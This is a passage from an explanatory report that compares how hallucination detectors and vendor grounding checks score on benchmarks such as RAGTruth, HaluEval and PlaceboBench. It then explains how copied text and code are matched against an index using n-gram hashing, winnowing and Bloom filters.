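Researchers don't always agree on which errors count as natural. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how these tests are built, classes FAVABench as synthetic, whereas Chen and colleagues class it as natural. *Mycelium* also describes an intermediate kind, in which researchers make errors more likely without writing them. For example, the PsiloQA test set withholds the text that a model needs to answer a question. The resulting errors are the model's own, but this kind of failure is more common in the test set than it would be in a normal deployment.

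### Fixing the miss rate in advance

A company may want to limit the share of errors that get through, whatever the cost in false alarms. Sinha, an independent researcher, tested this in December 2025 with conformal calibration, a statistical method that sets a detector's threshold from a sample of known errors. For a miss rate of about 5%, it works like this:

1. Collect several hundred answers known to be bad, and have the detector give each a suspicion score.
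2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Set the threshold at the score in position (n + 1) × 0.05, where n is the number of bad answers. With 599 answers, this is the 30th lowest score.
4. Flag every new answer that scores at or above the threshold.

The 599 scores leave 600 places where a new score could fall, counting both ends. If the new answer is bad in the same way as the sample, its score is equally likely to fall in any of them. Thirty of those places are below the threshold, so the chance of missing the error is 30/600, or 5%.

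The calculation doesn't use any good answers, so it doesn't limit the rate of false alarms. It also assumes future errors will resemble the sample. A company that changes its chatbot's model would need to collect new errors and recalibrate.

Sinha applied the method to a score that combined embedding similarity, entailment and a word-by-word comparison:

| Test answers | Bad answers missed | Good answers flagged |
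|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped between questions | 4.2% | 0% |
| Biographies by GPT-3 | 3.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | 5.5% | 88% |
| HaluEval | 5.5% | 100% |

In every test, the miss rate stayed close to its target. On the swapped answers, the good answers scored well below the threshold of 0.47, so the detector separated the two groups easily. On HaluEval, many bad answers looked so similar to their sources that the threshold had to fall to 0.06, and the detector flagged every good answer as well. Even when Sinha allowed the detector to miss 20% of HaluEval's errors, it flagged 90% of the good answers.

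The RAGTruth result is based on only 65 good answers, so the actual false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 95%. Even at 77%, the detector would be useless for blocking answers automatically.

Sinha also tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as a judge on 200 HaluEval answers. It flagged 7% of the good answers and missed a third of the bad ones. Sinha estimates that the combined score would have flagged about 78% of the good answers at the same miss rate. Because the judge answered only yes or no, it had no threshold to lower, and the test doesn't show how many good answers it would flag if it had to catch 95% of the bad ones.

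Sinha calls HaluEval's errors real because ChatGPT wrote them, while Chen and colleagues call them injected because ChatGPT wrote them on request. The second description is more accurate, so the table's gap between 0% and 100% reflects the difference between crude and plausible injected errors. RAGTruth is the better guide to natural errors.

HaluEval was thus almost trivial for Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned model but impossible for Sinha's combined score. Both results can hold if the fine-tuned model learned patterns in ChatGPT's deliberate errors that similarity scores don't measure. A company can't infer much from either result about how well a detector would catch its own chatbot's mistakes.

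### Long documents

The sources in TRIVIA+ average 9,300 characters and run up to 94,000. The longest source in RAGTruth's question-answering portion has about 2,800. Every detector Chen and colleagues tested had a lower F1 on sources over 5,000 characters than on those under 1,000. The drop ranged from 0.09 for the plain judge to 0.23 for SelfCheckGPT with Claude's samples.

They take this as evidence that detectors degrade on long documents, but the test gives no clear evidence that length made the plain judge worse. Bad answers made up 40% of the answers with short sources and 28% of those with long ones, and F1 falls when bad answers are rarer, even if the detector works equally well. If the plain judge had kept its overall recall and false alarm rate throughout, this change alone would have lowered its F1 from about 0.73 to 0.64. Its actual F1 fell by about the same amount, from 0.71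 to 0.62.

The change in error rate only partly explains the other detectors' lower scores. It accounts for about 0.09 of the fine-tuned model's 0.22 drop in F1. That model's training may also have contributed, because the researchers left out the longest 16% of training examples.

Some detectors can't process long documents. ReDeEP, which analyses a model's internal attention patterns, ran out of memory on 14% to 22% of the TRIVIA+ test answers, even on a graphics processor with 95 gigabytes of memory. The researchers gave each of those answers a neutral score of 0.5.

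### Errors in the labels

A test can't measure a detector accurately if the test's labels are wrong. Even TRIVIA+'s trained annotators were right only about 77% of the time when working alone and 89% when two of them agreed. If a tenth of a test's final labels were wrong, a perfect detector would appear to be wrong on a tenth of the answers.

Kappa, one measure of labelling difficulty, compares people's agreement with what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.46 for TRIVIA+ answers with three independent votes. Short answers are easier to label. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) measured a kappa of 0.81 between two people who checked whether short answers were true.

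Labels from a language model cost less, but they can favour detectors that make the same mistakes as the model. Chen and colleagues had an LLM judge relabel TRIVIA+, and only 75% of its labels were correct. Against these labels, F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.93 for the detector that used an LLM judge with worked examples. This detector was nearly a copy of the judge that had made the labels, so the higher score mostly reflected how often the two agreed.

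The fine-tuned Mistral model had less in common with the labelling judge, and its F1 rose only from 0.66 to 0.71. When the researchers instead reversed 15% of the human labels at random, the score of the judge with examples fell to 0.61. Labelling mistakes therefore lowered a detector's measured score somewhat when they were random, but raised it well above its true level when the detector made the same mistakes.

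Human annotators can also miss natural errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* reports that a second annotation of 408 RAGTruth examples found many unsupported passages that the original annotators had missed. When a detector flags one of these passages, the flag counts as a false alarm under the original labels.

The definition of an error also affects the labels. In open question answering, tests of detectors usually compare each answer with a short reference answer. Suppose the reference is "Ennio Morricone" and the answer adds, correctly, that he was born in Rome. If the labeller requires the reference to support every statement, this true answer counts as a hallucination.

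Even capable LLM judges need a clear definition of an error. Valjakka and colleagues tested seven judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 900 human-labelled answers. When told to look for contradictions and false statements instead of unsupported ones, the judges usually agreed more closely with the human labels and were less biased towards false alarms.

Scores for finding the exact words at fault are even less certain. Belikova and Rykov took 154 English examples that several people had marked independently and scored one person's marks, as if they were a detector's output, against the words that most of the others had marked. The person's average F1 was only 0.29 when the start and end points had to match, and 0.65 when overlapping characters counted. A detector that marks only "60" in a sentence about a returns policy could therefore fail the stricter measure if an annotator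 marked "within 60 days", even though both found the same mistake.

### Scores on FaithBench and LLM-AggreFact

FaithBench is the set of annotated summaries used by FaithJudge, which shows a judge the errors in other summaries of the same article. Tamber and colleagues explain that FaithBench's creators chose articles whose summaries existing detectors often disagreed about. This makes it useful for comparing detectors on difficult cases, but detectors are likely to have higher error rates on it than on a company's ordinary summaries.

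When o3-mini was the judge in FaithJudge, it reached a balanced accuracy of 84%, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4o and 61% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Combining the votes of GPT-4o and two large open models gave 81%, which was lower than o3-mini alone.

LLM-AggreFact is a broader benchmark that combines eleven human-labelled test sets, including part of RAGTruth. It tests whether detectors can tell if a document supports a single claim. Its main score is the average of the balanced accuracies on the eleven sets, so a set with 358 claims counts as much as one with more than 16,000.

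Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, compared the leading systems on its public leaderboard in November 2026. They work for Genstrata, the company that makes GauntletScore, which combines the verdicts of three models. The leaderboard scores that Bergeron and colleagues collected in 2025 for their own HalluGuard-4B show how much has changed:

| System | Reported in | RAGTruth claims | Average of 11 sets |
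|---|---|---|---|
| HalluGuard-4B | 2025 | 84.0% | 75.7% |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 84.3% | 75.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 2025 | 82.2% | 76.5% |
| MiniCheck, 7-billion-parameter version | 2025 | 84.0% | 77.4% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 2026 | 87.0% | 78.7% |
| Nimble-v4-max | 2026 | 90.5% | 79.5% |
| GauntletScore | 2026 | 87.8% | 79.5% |

HalluGuard-4B did about as well as GPT-4o, a respectable result for a model companies can run on their own hardware. The best average has since risen by only about two points, although the RAGTruth scores improved more. GauntletScore's 0.06-point lead over Nimble-v4-max is far smaller than the margin of error, which is about one point either way.

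Here too, balanced accuracy doesn't distinguish missed errors from false alarms. Hobbs and Hinson tested two of GauntletScore's component models separately, and each caught only about 67% of unsupported claims while wrongly rejecting about 11% of supported ones. They also tested the third component, a general-purpose model, alone on a sample of 2,992 claims. Its balanced accuracy was 79.6%, compared with 80.0% for the full system, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because the full system accepts evidence against a claim only when two models agree, it wrongly rejected fewer supported claims than the general-purpose model but missed more unsupported ones.

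Scores on some of the eleven test sets have barely improved. On ExpertQA, where specialists checked answers in their own fields, every leading system scores about 60%, close to GPT-4o's earlier 59.6%. When weak and strong detectors all get nearly the same low score, the cause is more likely to be unclear labels or incomplete documents than weak detectors.

Scores from different papers may not be comparable even when the test sets have the same names. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its 8-billion-parameter detector beat GPT-5.2 and o3 on these eleven sets plus one more. But it gives GPT-4o 68.3% on ExpertQA, nearly nine points more than the leaderboard does, so its results shouldn't be ranked with the leaderboard's.

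### What models from late 2026 change

The judges in the TRIVIA+ and Sinha tests date from 2024. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues tested much newer models, GPT-6 Sol and five decision models, on 2,675 whole RAGTruth answers, 35% of which were bad. Decision models return a probability for each of a few fixed verdicts instead of writing text. The costs are for checking 1,000 answers at the providers' list prices.

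| Model | Bad answers missed | Good answers flagged | Balanced accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7% | $4.10 |
| Decider (Perplexity) | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% | $0.03 |
| Jev (TypeSafe AI) | 20.6% | 14.4% | 82.5% | $0.08 |
| d1 (Liquid AI) | 41% | 7% | 75.8% | $0.07 |
| Clef (Cloudflare) | 60% | 3% | 68.2% | $0.41 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 2% | 70% | 64.0% | $0.16 |

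GPT-6 Sol and Perplexity's Decider have the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-6 Sol misses fewer bad answers and wrongly flags more good ones. At these rates, if a chatbot gave 1,000 answers and 100 were bad, GPT-6 Sol would miss about 6 bad answers and flag 259 good ones, while Decider would miss about 32 and flag 29 good ones. A bank that sends every flagged answer to an employee might prefer GPT-6 Sol if missed errors are expensive, but nearly three out of four flags would be wrong.

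An error rate of 10% is plausible for current models. Hobbs and Hinson cite Vectara's leaderboard from October 2026, where the latest models from four leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, hallucinated in 6.5% to 19.2% of their summaries.

The newer models were not clearly better than the older judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at telling good answers from bad ones. On RAGTruth's question-answering portion, GPT-6 Sol and Decider each had a balanced accuracy of 81%, and Jev had 82%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 82.5% on the same portion in Chen and colleagues' test, which used a different prompt.

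Missing labels may make detectors' progress look smaller than it is. Liu and colleagues used RAGTruth's original labels, under which about 500 of GPT-6 Sol's flags count as false alarms. Some of those flags probably mark errors that the original annotators overlooked. Finding out how many would require a new human review of the flagged answers.

The cost of a given level of accuracy has clearly fallen. Decider and Jev match GPT-6 Sol's balanced accuracy for about 1% to 2% of its cost, and they answer in about a third of a second instead of two seconds. Sending Jev the roughly one-fifth of answers where Decider's confidence was lowest raised balanced accuracy slightly, to about 84%, still at little more than 1% of GPT-6 Sol's cost.

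GPT-6 Sol's confidence is a poor guide to which of its verdicts need a second check. Across this test and four others in the same paper, its confidence was at least 90% for 88% of all its verdicts and for 69% of the wrong ones.

A newer model can also be stricter without being more accurate. *DeepSciVerify* (2026) compared how well models judge whether a scientific paper's abstract supports a claim. GPT-5.4 recognised 62% of supported claims and wrongly decided that 33% lacked enough evidence. The much older GPT-4 recognised 81%, and its accuracy was more even across the possible verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite bias to GPT-5.4. A company that replaces its judge with a newer model may therefore get many more or many fewer flags, even if its chatbot's answers haven't changed.

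Detectors also miss answers with fewer errors more often. On RAGTruth, Decider caught 96% of answers with three or more marked errors but only 57% of those with one. GPT-6 Sol caught 99% and 91%, respectively. Decider caught 42% of answers whose errors were all subtle, and GPT-6 Sol caught 78%.

This could become a bigger problem as chatbots improve, because their bad answers may contain fewer and subtler errors. The answers in RAGTruth come from models released in 2023, and even among these, Decider and Jev had more trouble with answers from the stronger models, although GPT-6 Sol did not. Decider's balanced accuracy was 85% on answers from Llama 2 but only 54% on those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where guessing would score 50%. If its false alarm rate on the GPT answers was near its usual 3%, it caught only about one in nine of the bad ones, though this estimate is rough because the GPT models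 made relatively few errors. GPT-6 Sol's balanced accuracy on the same answers was 80%, so a company whose chatbot runs on a strong model may have to pay for a strong judge as well.

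## How do the commercial services perform when others test them?

Companies that sell competing detectors have run most of the outside tests of Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's grounding checks. The best of the three services was right about 62% of the time in one test and 78% in another, and the testers' own products usually came first. A hallucination here means a statement that the source doesn't support, except in tests by the company Cleanlab, which counted any wrong answer.

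### Amazon's own figure

Of the three vendors, only Amazon seems to have published a detection rate for its grounding check. Amazon claims in the AWS launch post, *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations* (2024), that the check filters over 75% of hallucinated responses in RAG and summarisation. The miss rate would then be below 25%, but the post doesn't describe the test answers, the threshold or the false alarm rate. Without a false alarm rate the figure means little, because a service that blocked every answer would filter all the hallucinated ones.

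AWS may also no longer make this claim. In April 2026, its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* product page gave percentages for blocking harmful content and for Automated Reasoning, but none for the grounding check. Chen and colleagues, some of whom work at Amazon, tested several detectors on TRIVIA+, but not the one that Amazon sells.

### Questions from healthcare professionals

The services did worst on natural errors in answers based on long sources. Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison* describes a 2026 test on PlaceboBench, a set of 69 questions that healthcare professionals had sent to drug information centres. Seven language models answered each question from official European Medicines Agency documents, and human annotators marked the unsupported passages in the resulting 483 answers. According to the news site AI-Radar, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest hallucination rate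 and tended to invent clinical protocols or tests that weren't in the documents.

Blue Guardrails, which sells a detector, tested its own product and six others on the answers. Amazon's check judged 62.3% of them correctly and Vectara's 53.6%, with Microsoft's, Google's and MiniCheck in between. RAGAS, an LLM judge, scored 62.0% using GPT-5.2. Blue Guardrails' own product scored 94.4%, with about 27 mistakes compared with Amazon's 182.

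The better baseline for these scores is the 55% that a program would get by flagging nothing. Amazon's check beat that by only seven points, and Vectara's fell short of it. Blue Guardrails instead compares the scores with the 45% that a program would get by flagging every answer.

Part of the shortfall comes from how Blue Guardrails set the thresholds. For Amazon, Vectara and RAGAS, it picked the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the test answers. Tuning on the test data normally makes a detector look better, and it did raise the F1 scores, but it can lower accuracy. F1 ignores good answers that pass, so a detector can score well despite many false alarms. On these answers, flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.62 but an accuracy of only 45%. Had Blue Guardrails tuned for accuracy, no detector with an adjustable threshold could have scored below 55%, because the threshold could always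 be set to flag nothing. A detector whose scores cleanly separated good answers from bad ones would have done well under either rule, but these detectors did not.

The length of the sources probably lowered scores too. For 189 of the 483 answers, the source was longer than the 55,000 characters that Microsoft's service accepts, so Blue Guardrails tested Microsoft on only the other 294, which were probably easier. RAGTruth's sources are far shorter, which may help explain why GPT-6 Sol did much better as a judge on RAGTruth than GPT-5.2, also a recent model, did on Blue Guardrails' test, where it scored poorly.

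Microsoft's and Google's services and MiniCheck also mark the specific statements at fault. Their F1 scores for this were between 22% and 24%, compared with 92.3% for Blue Guardrails. Google's service and MiniCheck mark whole sentences, which would lower their scores wherever the annotators marked only a few words.

Blue Guardrails' scores for its own product are hard to take at face value, because they imply closer agreement with human labels than the people who labelled earlier test sets had with one another. PlaceboBench may have cleaner labels than those sets. But Blue Guardrails built both the detector and the test, so the detector and the annotators probably share a definition of an unsupported statement, while the rival tools were each designed around a different one. A team with no connection to the company would need to label new answers before anyone could tell how much of the 32-point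 lead is real.

### Swapped answers

Shelf's *Exposing the Limitations of Azure Groundedness Service in Detecting Hallucinations* reports that Microsoft's service did poorly on much cruder errors. The undated post cites research from 2024. Shelf took 1,000 questions, with their passages and answers, from AdversarialQA, a dataset of questions that people wrote to defeat earlier models. It then shuffled 250 of the answers among themselves, so a question about a battle might be paired with the name of a chemist.

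Microsoft's service flagged 88 of the 250 swapped answers and 33 of the 750 original ones, so it missed 65% of the bad answers and wrongly flagged 4.4% of the good ones. That miss rate would be alarming if the test was fair, because a fairly simple score perfectly separated swapped answers from good ones in Sinha's experiments.

Shelf's test may well have been unfair. Answers in AdversarialQA are short phrases copied from a passage, and a phrase such as "1931" is a claim only when paired with a question, such as when a museum opened. Microsoft's service accepts the user's question in its question-answering setting, but Shelf describes the inputs as the generated content and the source, and the code in its post leaves out the call to the service. If Shelf didn't send the questions, the service was checking fragments. That wouldn't explain every miss, because a chemist's name that appears nowhere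 in a passage about a battle should look suspicious even without the question.

A later test suggests that the format of the answers affected Shelf's result. *HalluMix* (Emery, Goitia and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to turn single-word answers into full sentences, so that "Red" became "The car is red." On its examples from SQuAD v2, a dataset closely related to Shelf's, Microsoft's service was 91% accurate. The two tests differ in other ways, and Microsoft may have changed the service between them, but Shelf's 35% recall isn't a reliable estimate of how often the service catches errors in ordinary sentences.

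Shelf also compares Microsoft's F1 of 0.47 with published RAGTruth scores of 0.63 for GPT-4 and 0.79 for a fine-tuned Llama model. That comparison is invalid because RAGTruth contains different errors in different proportions. Shelf didn't enter a detector of its own, but it sells software that finds outdated and conflicting documents in a company's files. Companies have more reason to buy it if they believe that checks on the output don't work.

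### Rankings that change with the task

Emery and colleagues work at Quotient AI, another company that sells a detector. They assembled about 6,500 examples from existing datasets, covering summaries, answers to questions and pairs of sentences labelled for entailment. Half of the examples were bad, so the false alarm rates below can be calculated from the published accuracy and recall. They didn't test Amazon's check.

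| Detector | Bad answers missed | Good answers flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotient Detections | 7% | 29% | 82% |
| MiniCheck, 7-billion-parameter version | 6% | 33% | 81% |
| Lynx, 8-billion-parameter version | 8% | 30% | 81% |
| RAGAS | 5% | 38% | 79% |
| Microsoft | 21% | 23% | 78% |
| Vectara, HHEM-2.1-Open | 16% | 34% | 75% |
| Google | 9% | 46% | 73% |

Microsoft's service missed the most bad answers and wrongly flagged the fewest good ones. Google's caught more than nine in ten of the bad answers but wrongly flagged nearly half of the good ones. At these rates, if 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers were bad, Microsoft's service would catch about 80 and wrongly flag about 200 good ones, while Google's would catch about 92 and wrongly flag more than 400.

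These averages combine tasks on which the services performed very differently. On one set of short sentence pairs, Microsoft's service was 94% accurate and Google's 76%. On summaries of government reports, Google's was 88% accurate and Microsoft's 50%, no better than chance. A company that summarises long reports could choose the wrong service if it went by the overall ranking. Quotient's own product was only 60% accurate on the government reports. Emery and colleagues explain that detectors which check one sentence at a time tend to flag too much in long summaries, because they judge each sentence without the context that gives it meaning.

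The bad answers were easier to catch than most natural errors. For example, Emery and colleagues made bad summaries by pairing real summaries with unrelated documents. The services therefore probably miss a larger share of errors in ordinary use than the table shows.

The false alarm rates may be overstated. Emery and colleagues added ten irrelevant passages to the sources of good answers, to imitate a search that returns some useless results. They didn't do this for bad answers, in case an added passage happened to support one. Any confusion from the extra text could therefore cause only false alarms. Microsoft's service also returned no verdict on 304 of the longest examples, which Emery and colleagues acknowledge may have raised its score.

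The test favored Google in one respect. Emery and colleagues treated Google's support score as the probability that an answer is faithful and flagged anything below 0.5. But the score is roughly the share of claims that are supported, so an answer with one invented sentence out of four would score about 0.75 and pass. This hardly mattered for summaries of the wrong document, where nearly every sentence was unsupported. Natural errors often affect a single sentence, so the same threshold could miss most of them.

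Guardrails AI, which sells software for adding checks to AI applications, ranks several of the same detectors in its *AI Guardrails Index*. Its own detector came first with 0.77. MiniCheck scored 0.75, Microsoft 0.65, Vectara 0.63 and Google 0.50. The leaderboard is undated, and it is unclear what the scores measure, though the company refers to accuracy in its summary. If they are balanced accuracy, Google's result is no better than chance. If they are recall, Google's service caught half of the errors, but its false alarm rate is unknown.

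The index's 693 examples do at least contain more specific errors than a swapped summary, such as a wrong name, a wrong action or an invented circumstance. But the published breakdown has no category for good answers, so readers can't tell how much false alarms counted. The response times are also suspect, because the table lists 0.53 milliseconds for Microsoft's service and a request normally takes longer than that to cross the internet. The unit is probably seconds, in which case Guardrails AI's own detector takes more than four seconds per answer, about eight times as long as Microsoft's.

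### When any wrong answer counts

Cleanlab sells the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM), which combines a language model's assessment of an answer with token probabilities and agreement between samples. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana and Mueller, 2025), published on the company's website in April 2025, compares TLM with four other methods on six datasets. Cleanlab lists Mueller as a co-founder and its chief scientist. The comparison doesn't include services from Microsoft, Amazon or Google, but it covers Vectara's HHEM 2.1 and the larger version of Lynx, which a company might use instead.

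TLM ranked first or second on every dataset. An ordinary LLM judge was often close behind. Both ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, inexpensive model. The specially trained detectors were less consistent, and some did little better than chance on some datasets. On DROP, where questions require counting or comparing figures in a passage, Sardana and Mueller found only TLM and the judge useful. None of the methods worked well on ELI5, a set of simplified explanations. One incorrect answer from that set placed nitrogen-fixing bacteria on the roots of corn and wheat instead of legumes, the plants named in the source.

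Sardana and Mueller's definition of an error helped TLM, because they tested whether detectors could find incorrect answers, not just unsupported ones. If a financial report gives sales for 2020 and 2021, and a chatbot answers a question about 2021 with the 2020 figure, a groundedness detector might pass the answer because the number is in the source. A model that works through the question is more likely to catch the mistake. That is a fair reason for a customer who cares only about right answers to prefer TLM or a judge, but it doesn't show that HHEM is bad at checking whether a source supports a statement.

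Sardana and Mueller did take some care to test rival detectors fairly. They gave HHEM the question along with the source because this improved its results, and they didn't test Lynx on the four datasets that its developers had used to train it. Emery and colleagues tested Lynx on two of those datasets, DROP and PubMedQA. It had the highest accuracy of any detector on both, so its place in the HalluMix table probably overstates how well it performs.

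An earlier Cleanlab test shows how easily a tester could make a rival's tool look broken by publishing only the first result. In *Benchmarking Hallucination Detection Methods in RAG* (Goh, Auner and colleagues, 2024), RAGAS returned no score for 83.5% of answers about company accounts and 58.9% of answers from DROP. RAGAS first splits an answer into statements, and many of these answers were just numbers. Adding a full stop to each answer and switching to a newer model nearly eliminated the failures, but hardly improved detection on the company accounts.

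Goh and colleagues left HaluEval and RAGTruth out of their results because they had found significant errors in the labels. Other researchers have since found many unlabelled errors in RAGTruth, so the complaint is reasonable. But a seller that chooses which datasets to exclude can also drop the ones where its product does badly. Goh and colleagues give RAGAS's failure rate on RAGTruth, so they ran at least that tool on it, but they published no detection scores for the dataset.

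Sardana's *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025) presents the same comparison. It lists San Jose State University as the only affiliation and has no statement of interests, although Cleanlab hosts the code and one of the datasets. It shouldn't be counted as independent confirmation of the results on Cleanlab's website.

### Testers with less at stake

Caylent, a consultancy that builds generative AI systems on AWS, has little to gain from criticising Amazon. Its *Evaluating Contextual Grounding in Agentic RAG Chatbots with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes using the grounding check on a chatbot for a legal services firm. The check worked well on short, isolated questions, but in longer conversations it often gave low scores to answers that the sources supported. A customer who blocked every answer that scored below a fixed threshold would have lost more good answers as the conversation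 went on.

Caylent gives no numbers, and Amazon doesn't support the Classic tier for conversational chatbots. Caylent also submitted the whole conversation as the grounding source, so if the chatbot invents a filing deadline in its first answer and repeats it in its third, the source contains the invented deadline and appears to support the repetition.

Caylent switched to using a Claude model as a judge and found the scores more stable. Stable scores are easier to monitor but not necessarily more accurate, and Caylent doesn't report how often either method agreed with a human reviewer.

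*AI Hallucination Detection Tools* describes a June 2026 test of three other commercial products by Ermut, who sells none of them. The test used 50 correct and 50 hallucinated answers to factual questions, each with its source. A detector from Weights & Biases was 91% accurate and one from Arize 90%, a difference of one answer. With only 100 answers, a score of 91% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 84% to 95%. The results can't be compared with Microsoft's or Google's, because those services weren't tested on the same answers.

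### What a rival's test can establish

When a company tests its own product against competitors, a first-place result is very weak evidence that the product is better. The company chooses the datasets, the definition of an error and the settings for every competitor, and it can improve its own product until it wins. It also decides whether to publish, and it would have little reason to announce that its detector came fifth. The seller's product would therefore come first in most published comparisons even if every tester were honest.

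A tester's ranking of other companies' products is more informative, because the tester gains little from putting one competitor above another. Four outside products appear in both Quotient's and Guardrails AI's tests, and they finished in the same order in each: MiniCheck first, then Microsoft, Vectara and Google. MiniCheck's position is the least certain, because Guardrails AI offers a version of it to customers. Google's last place seems more reliable, but only for test sets like these, because its service did well on summaries of government reports.

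Test results also deserve some weight when they count against the company that published them. Quotient published the tasks on which its product failed, and Cleanlab reported that a plain judge often came close to its own TLM. A company choosing a detector could therefore reasonably consider a plain judge, even when a specialist vendor ranks it lower in its chart.

None of the tests gives a dependable error rate for Microsoft, Amazon or Google. Microsoft's accuracy was 78% on HalluMix and no higher than 62% on PlaceboBench. Close to half the answers were bad in both tests, so the share of bad answers can't explain the gap. The most likely causes are PlaceboBench's naturally occurring errors and longer sources. Both are common in real deployments, so the PlaceboBench figure is probably the better guide for a company with long technical documents.

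Old results may not apply to the current services either. Tests of the AWS check in its default Classic tier don't show how well the Standard tier performs, and Microsoft and Google can replace the model behind a service without changing its name.

A company that wants to know a detector's error rate on its own chatbot has to measure it, and the precision of the measured miss rate is limited by the number of bad answers in the sample. If staff label 300 answers and find 30 bad ones, six of which the detector missed, the measured miss rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 39%. Narrowing that range to about five points either way would take around 250 bad answers, which means labelling 2,500 answers if one in ten is bad.

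## How do services flag copyrighted text and code?

Checks for copied text and code compare a model's output with the vendor's index of existing works and flag any shared passage that reaches a set length. Microsoft, GitHub, Amazon and Google all offer such checks, but some publish very little about how long a match has to be or which works they search. A match is often a good reason to look at the copyright, but it doesn't establish infringement.

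### Matching one line against an index

Suppose a copyrighted song contains the line "I left my coat beside the river and the rain came down", and a chatbot reproduces it. Comparing the chatbot's answer with the full text of every known song would take too long, so the software searches an index prepared in advance:

1. Normalise the answer. The software converts it to lower case and removes punctuation and extra spaces, so that a missing comma can't hide a copy.
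2. Cut it into overlapping sequences of a fixed length, which researchers call n-grams or k-grams. The line has 12 words, so it contains 12 − 5 + 1 = 8 sequences of five words, starting with "i left my coat beside" and "left my coat beside the".
3. Hash each sequence. A hash function turns a piece of text into a number. The same text always gives the same number, and two different texts very rarely share one.
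4. Look up each number in the index, which lists the songs and positions where it occurs.
5. Join neighbouring matches from the same song into a single run. Eight in a row make a run of 8 + 5 − 1 = 12 words. If the run exceeds the limit, flag the answer.

With a limit of 11 words, the software flags the line.

Now suppose the chatbot writes "harbour" instead of "river". Only the seventh word differs, but five of the eight sequences contain it. The three that still match are "i left my coat beside", "left my coat beside the" and "and the rain came down". The longest shared run is now six words, so the answer passes, although anyone who knew the song would recognise the line.

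Lowering the limit to five words would catch the altered line, but it would also flag any answer containing a stock phrase such as "at the end of the day". It would be better to use the three matches to find the song, then compare the two lines in full. The altered line differs from the original by one edit in 12 words, so a rule that counts edits would treat it as a copy. Comparing full lines is slower, but the software has to do it only for the few songs that the hashes pick out.

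Code needs a different kind of normalisation. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003), a paper on detecting copied documents, describes replacing every variable name with the same letter. The lines "total = price + tax" and "pay = wage + bonus" would both become "V = V + V". Renaming variables would no longer disguise a copy, but unrelated code would match more often, so the software would have to require longer matches.

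Hashing every overlapping sequence takes less computation than processing each one from scratch, because each sequence differs from the last only at its two ends. For example, the first two five-digit sequences in 314159 are 31415 and 14159. The software can turn the first into the second by subtracting 30,000, multiplying by 10 and adding 9, without processing the four shared digits again.

### Fingerprints make the index smaller

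Document fingerprinting keeps only some of a text's hashes because storing them all would take too much space. A new sequence to hash starts at almost every character, and Schleimer and colleagues say each hash takes at least four bytes. Plain English text takes about one byte per character, so the full set of hashes would take at least about four times as much space as the text itself.

Keeping every tenth hash as a fingerprint fails because adding one character at the start of a copy shifts all the positions, so the copy gets different fingerprints from the original. Keeping only hashes that are divisible by a certain number solves that problem but leaves gaps of unpredictable length. On real web data, Schleimer and colleagues found passages much longer than an average web page in which this rule kept no hashes.

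Their own method, winnowing, slides a window along the hashes and keeps the smallest number in each window. Suppose the eight sequences of the song line have these hashes:

52, 31, 77, 64, 18, 90, 45, 26

With a window of three, the software first looks at 52, 31 and 77 and keeps 31. The next window gives 31 again, and the remaining ones add 18 and 26, so the index stores three hashes instead of eight. Because every window contributes a hash, the software is certain to find any shared run long enough to fill a window. For sequences of k words and windows of w hashes, the guarantee starts at

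w + k − 1 words

which is seven words here. The software can't detect runs shorter than k words, and for lengths in between, detection depends on luck.

The altered line shares a run of only six words with the song. The index contains the song's second and eighth sequences, neither of which includes the changed word, so the software would still find the song if it looked up every sequence in the answer. If the third and sixth sequences had had the smallest numbers, the index would contain only those two. Both include the changed word, so the software would find nothing.

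Wider windows save more space but can miss longer copied passages. On random data, winnowing with a window of w hashes keeps about 2/(w + 1) of all hashes. A window of 100 therefore keeps about 2%, but with five-word sequences it guarantees detection only for copied passages of at least 104 words.

Schleimer and colleagues used winnowing in MOSS, a service that looks for plagiarism in programming assignments. They saw no false matches and traced the few misses to bugs or user error, but they give no counts. They use "miss" to mean a shared passage that the software should have found, so the result doesn't show how well MOSS catches code that a student has thoroughly rewritten.

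### Bloom filters save space by forgetting the source

A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add a sequence, the software runs it through several hash functions. Each function picks one bit, and the software sets those bits to 1. To look up a sequence, it checks the bits that the same functions pick for that sequence. If any bit is 0, the sequence was never added. If all are 1, it was probably added, but other sequences may have set those bits instead.

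An exact lookup therefore never misses a sequence that the filter contains, but it sometimes reports one that isn't there. For n sequences, m bits and h hash functions, the chance of a false match is about

(1 − e^(−hn/m))^h

A Bloom filter with ten bits per sequence and seven hash functions has a false-positive rate of 0.8%. Ten bits is less than a third of the size of a four-byte hash, not counting any record of where the sequence came from. But without that record, the software can't identify which song matched. The operator also has to rebuild the filter when a song's copyright expires, because an ordinary Bloom filter doesn't allow deletions.

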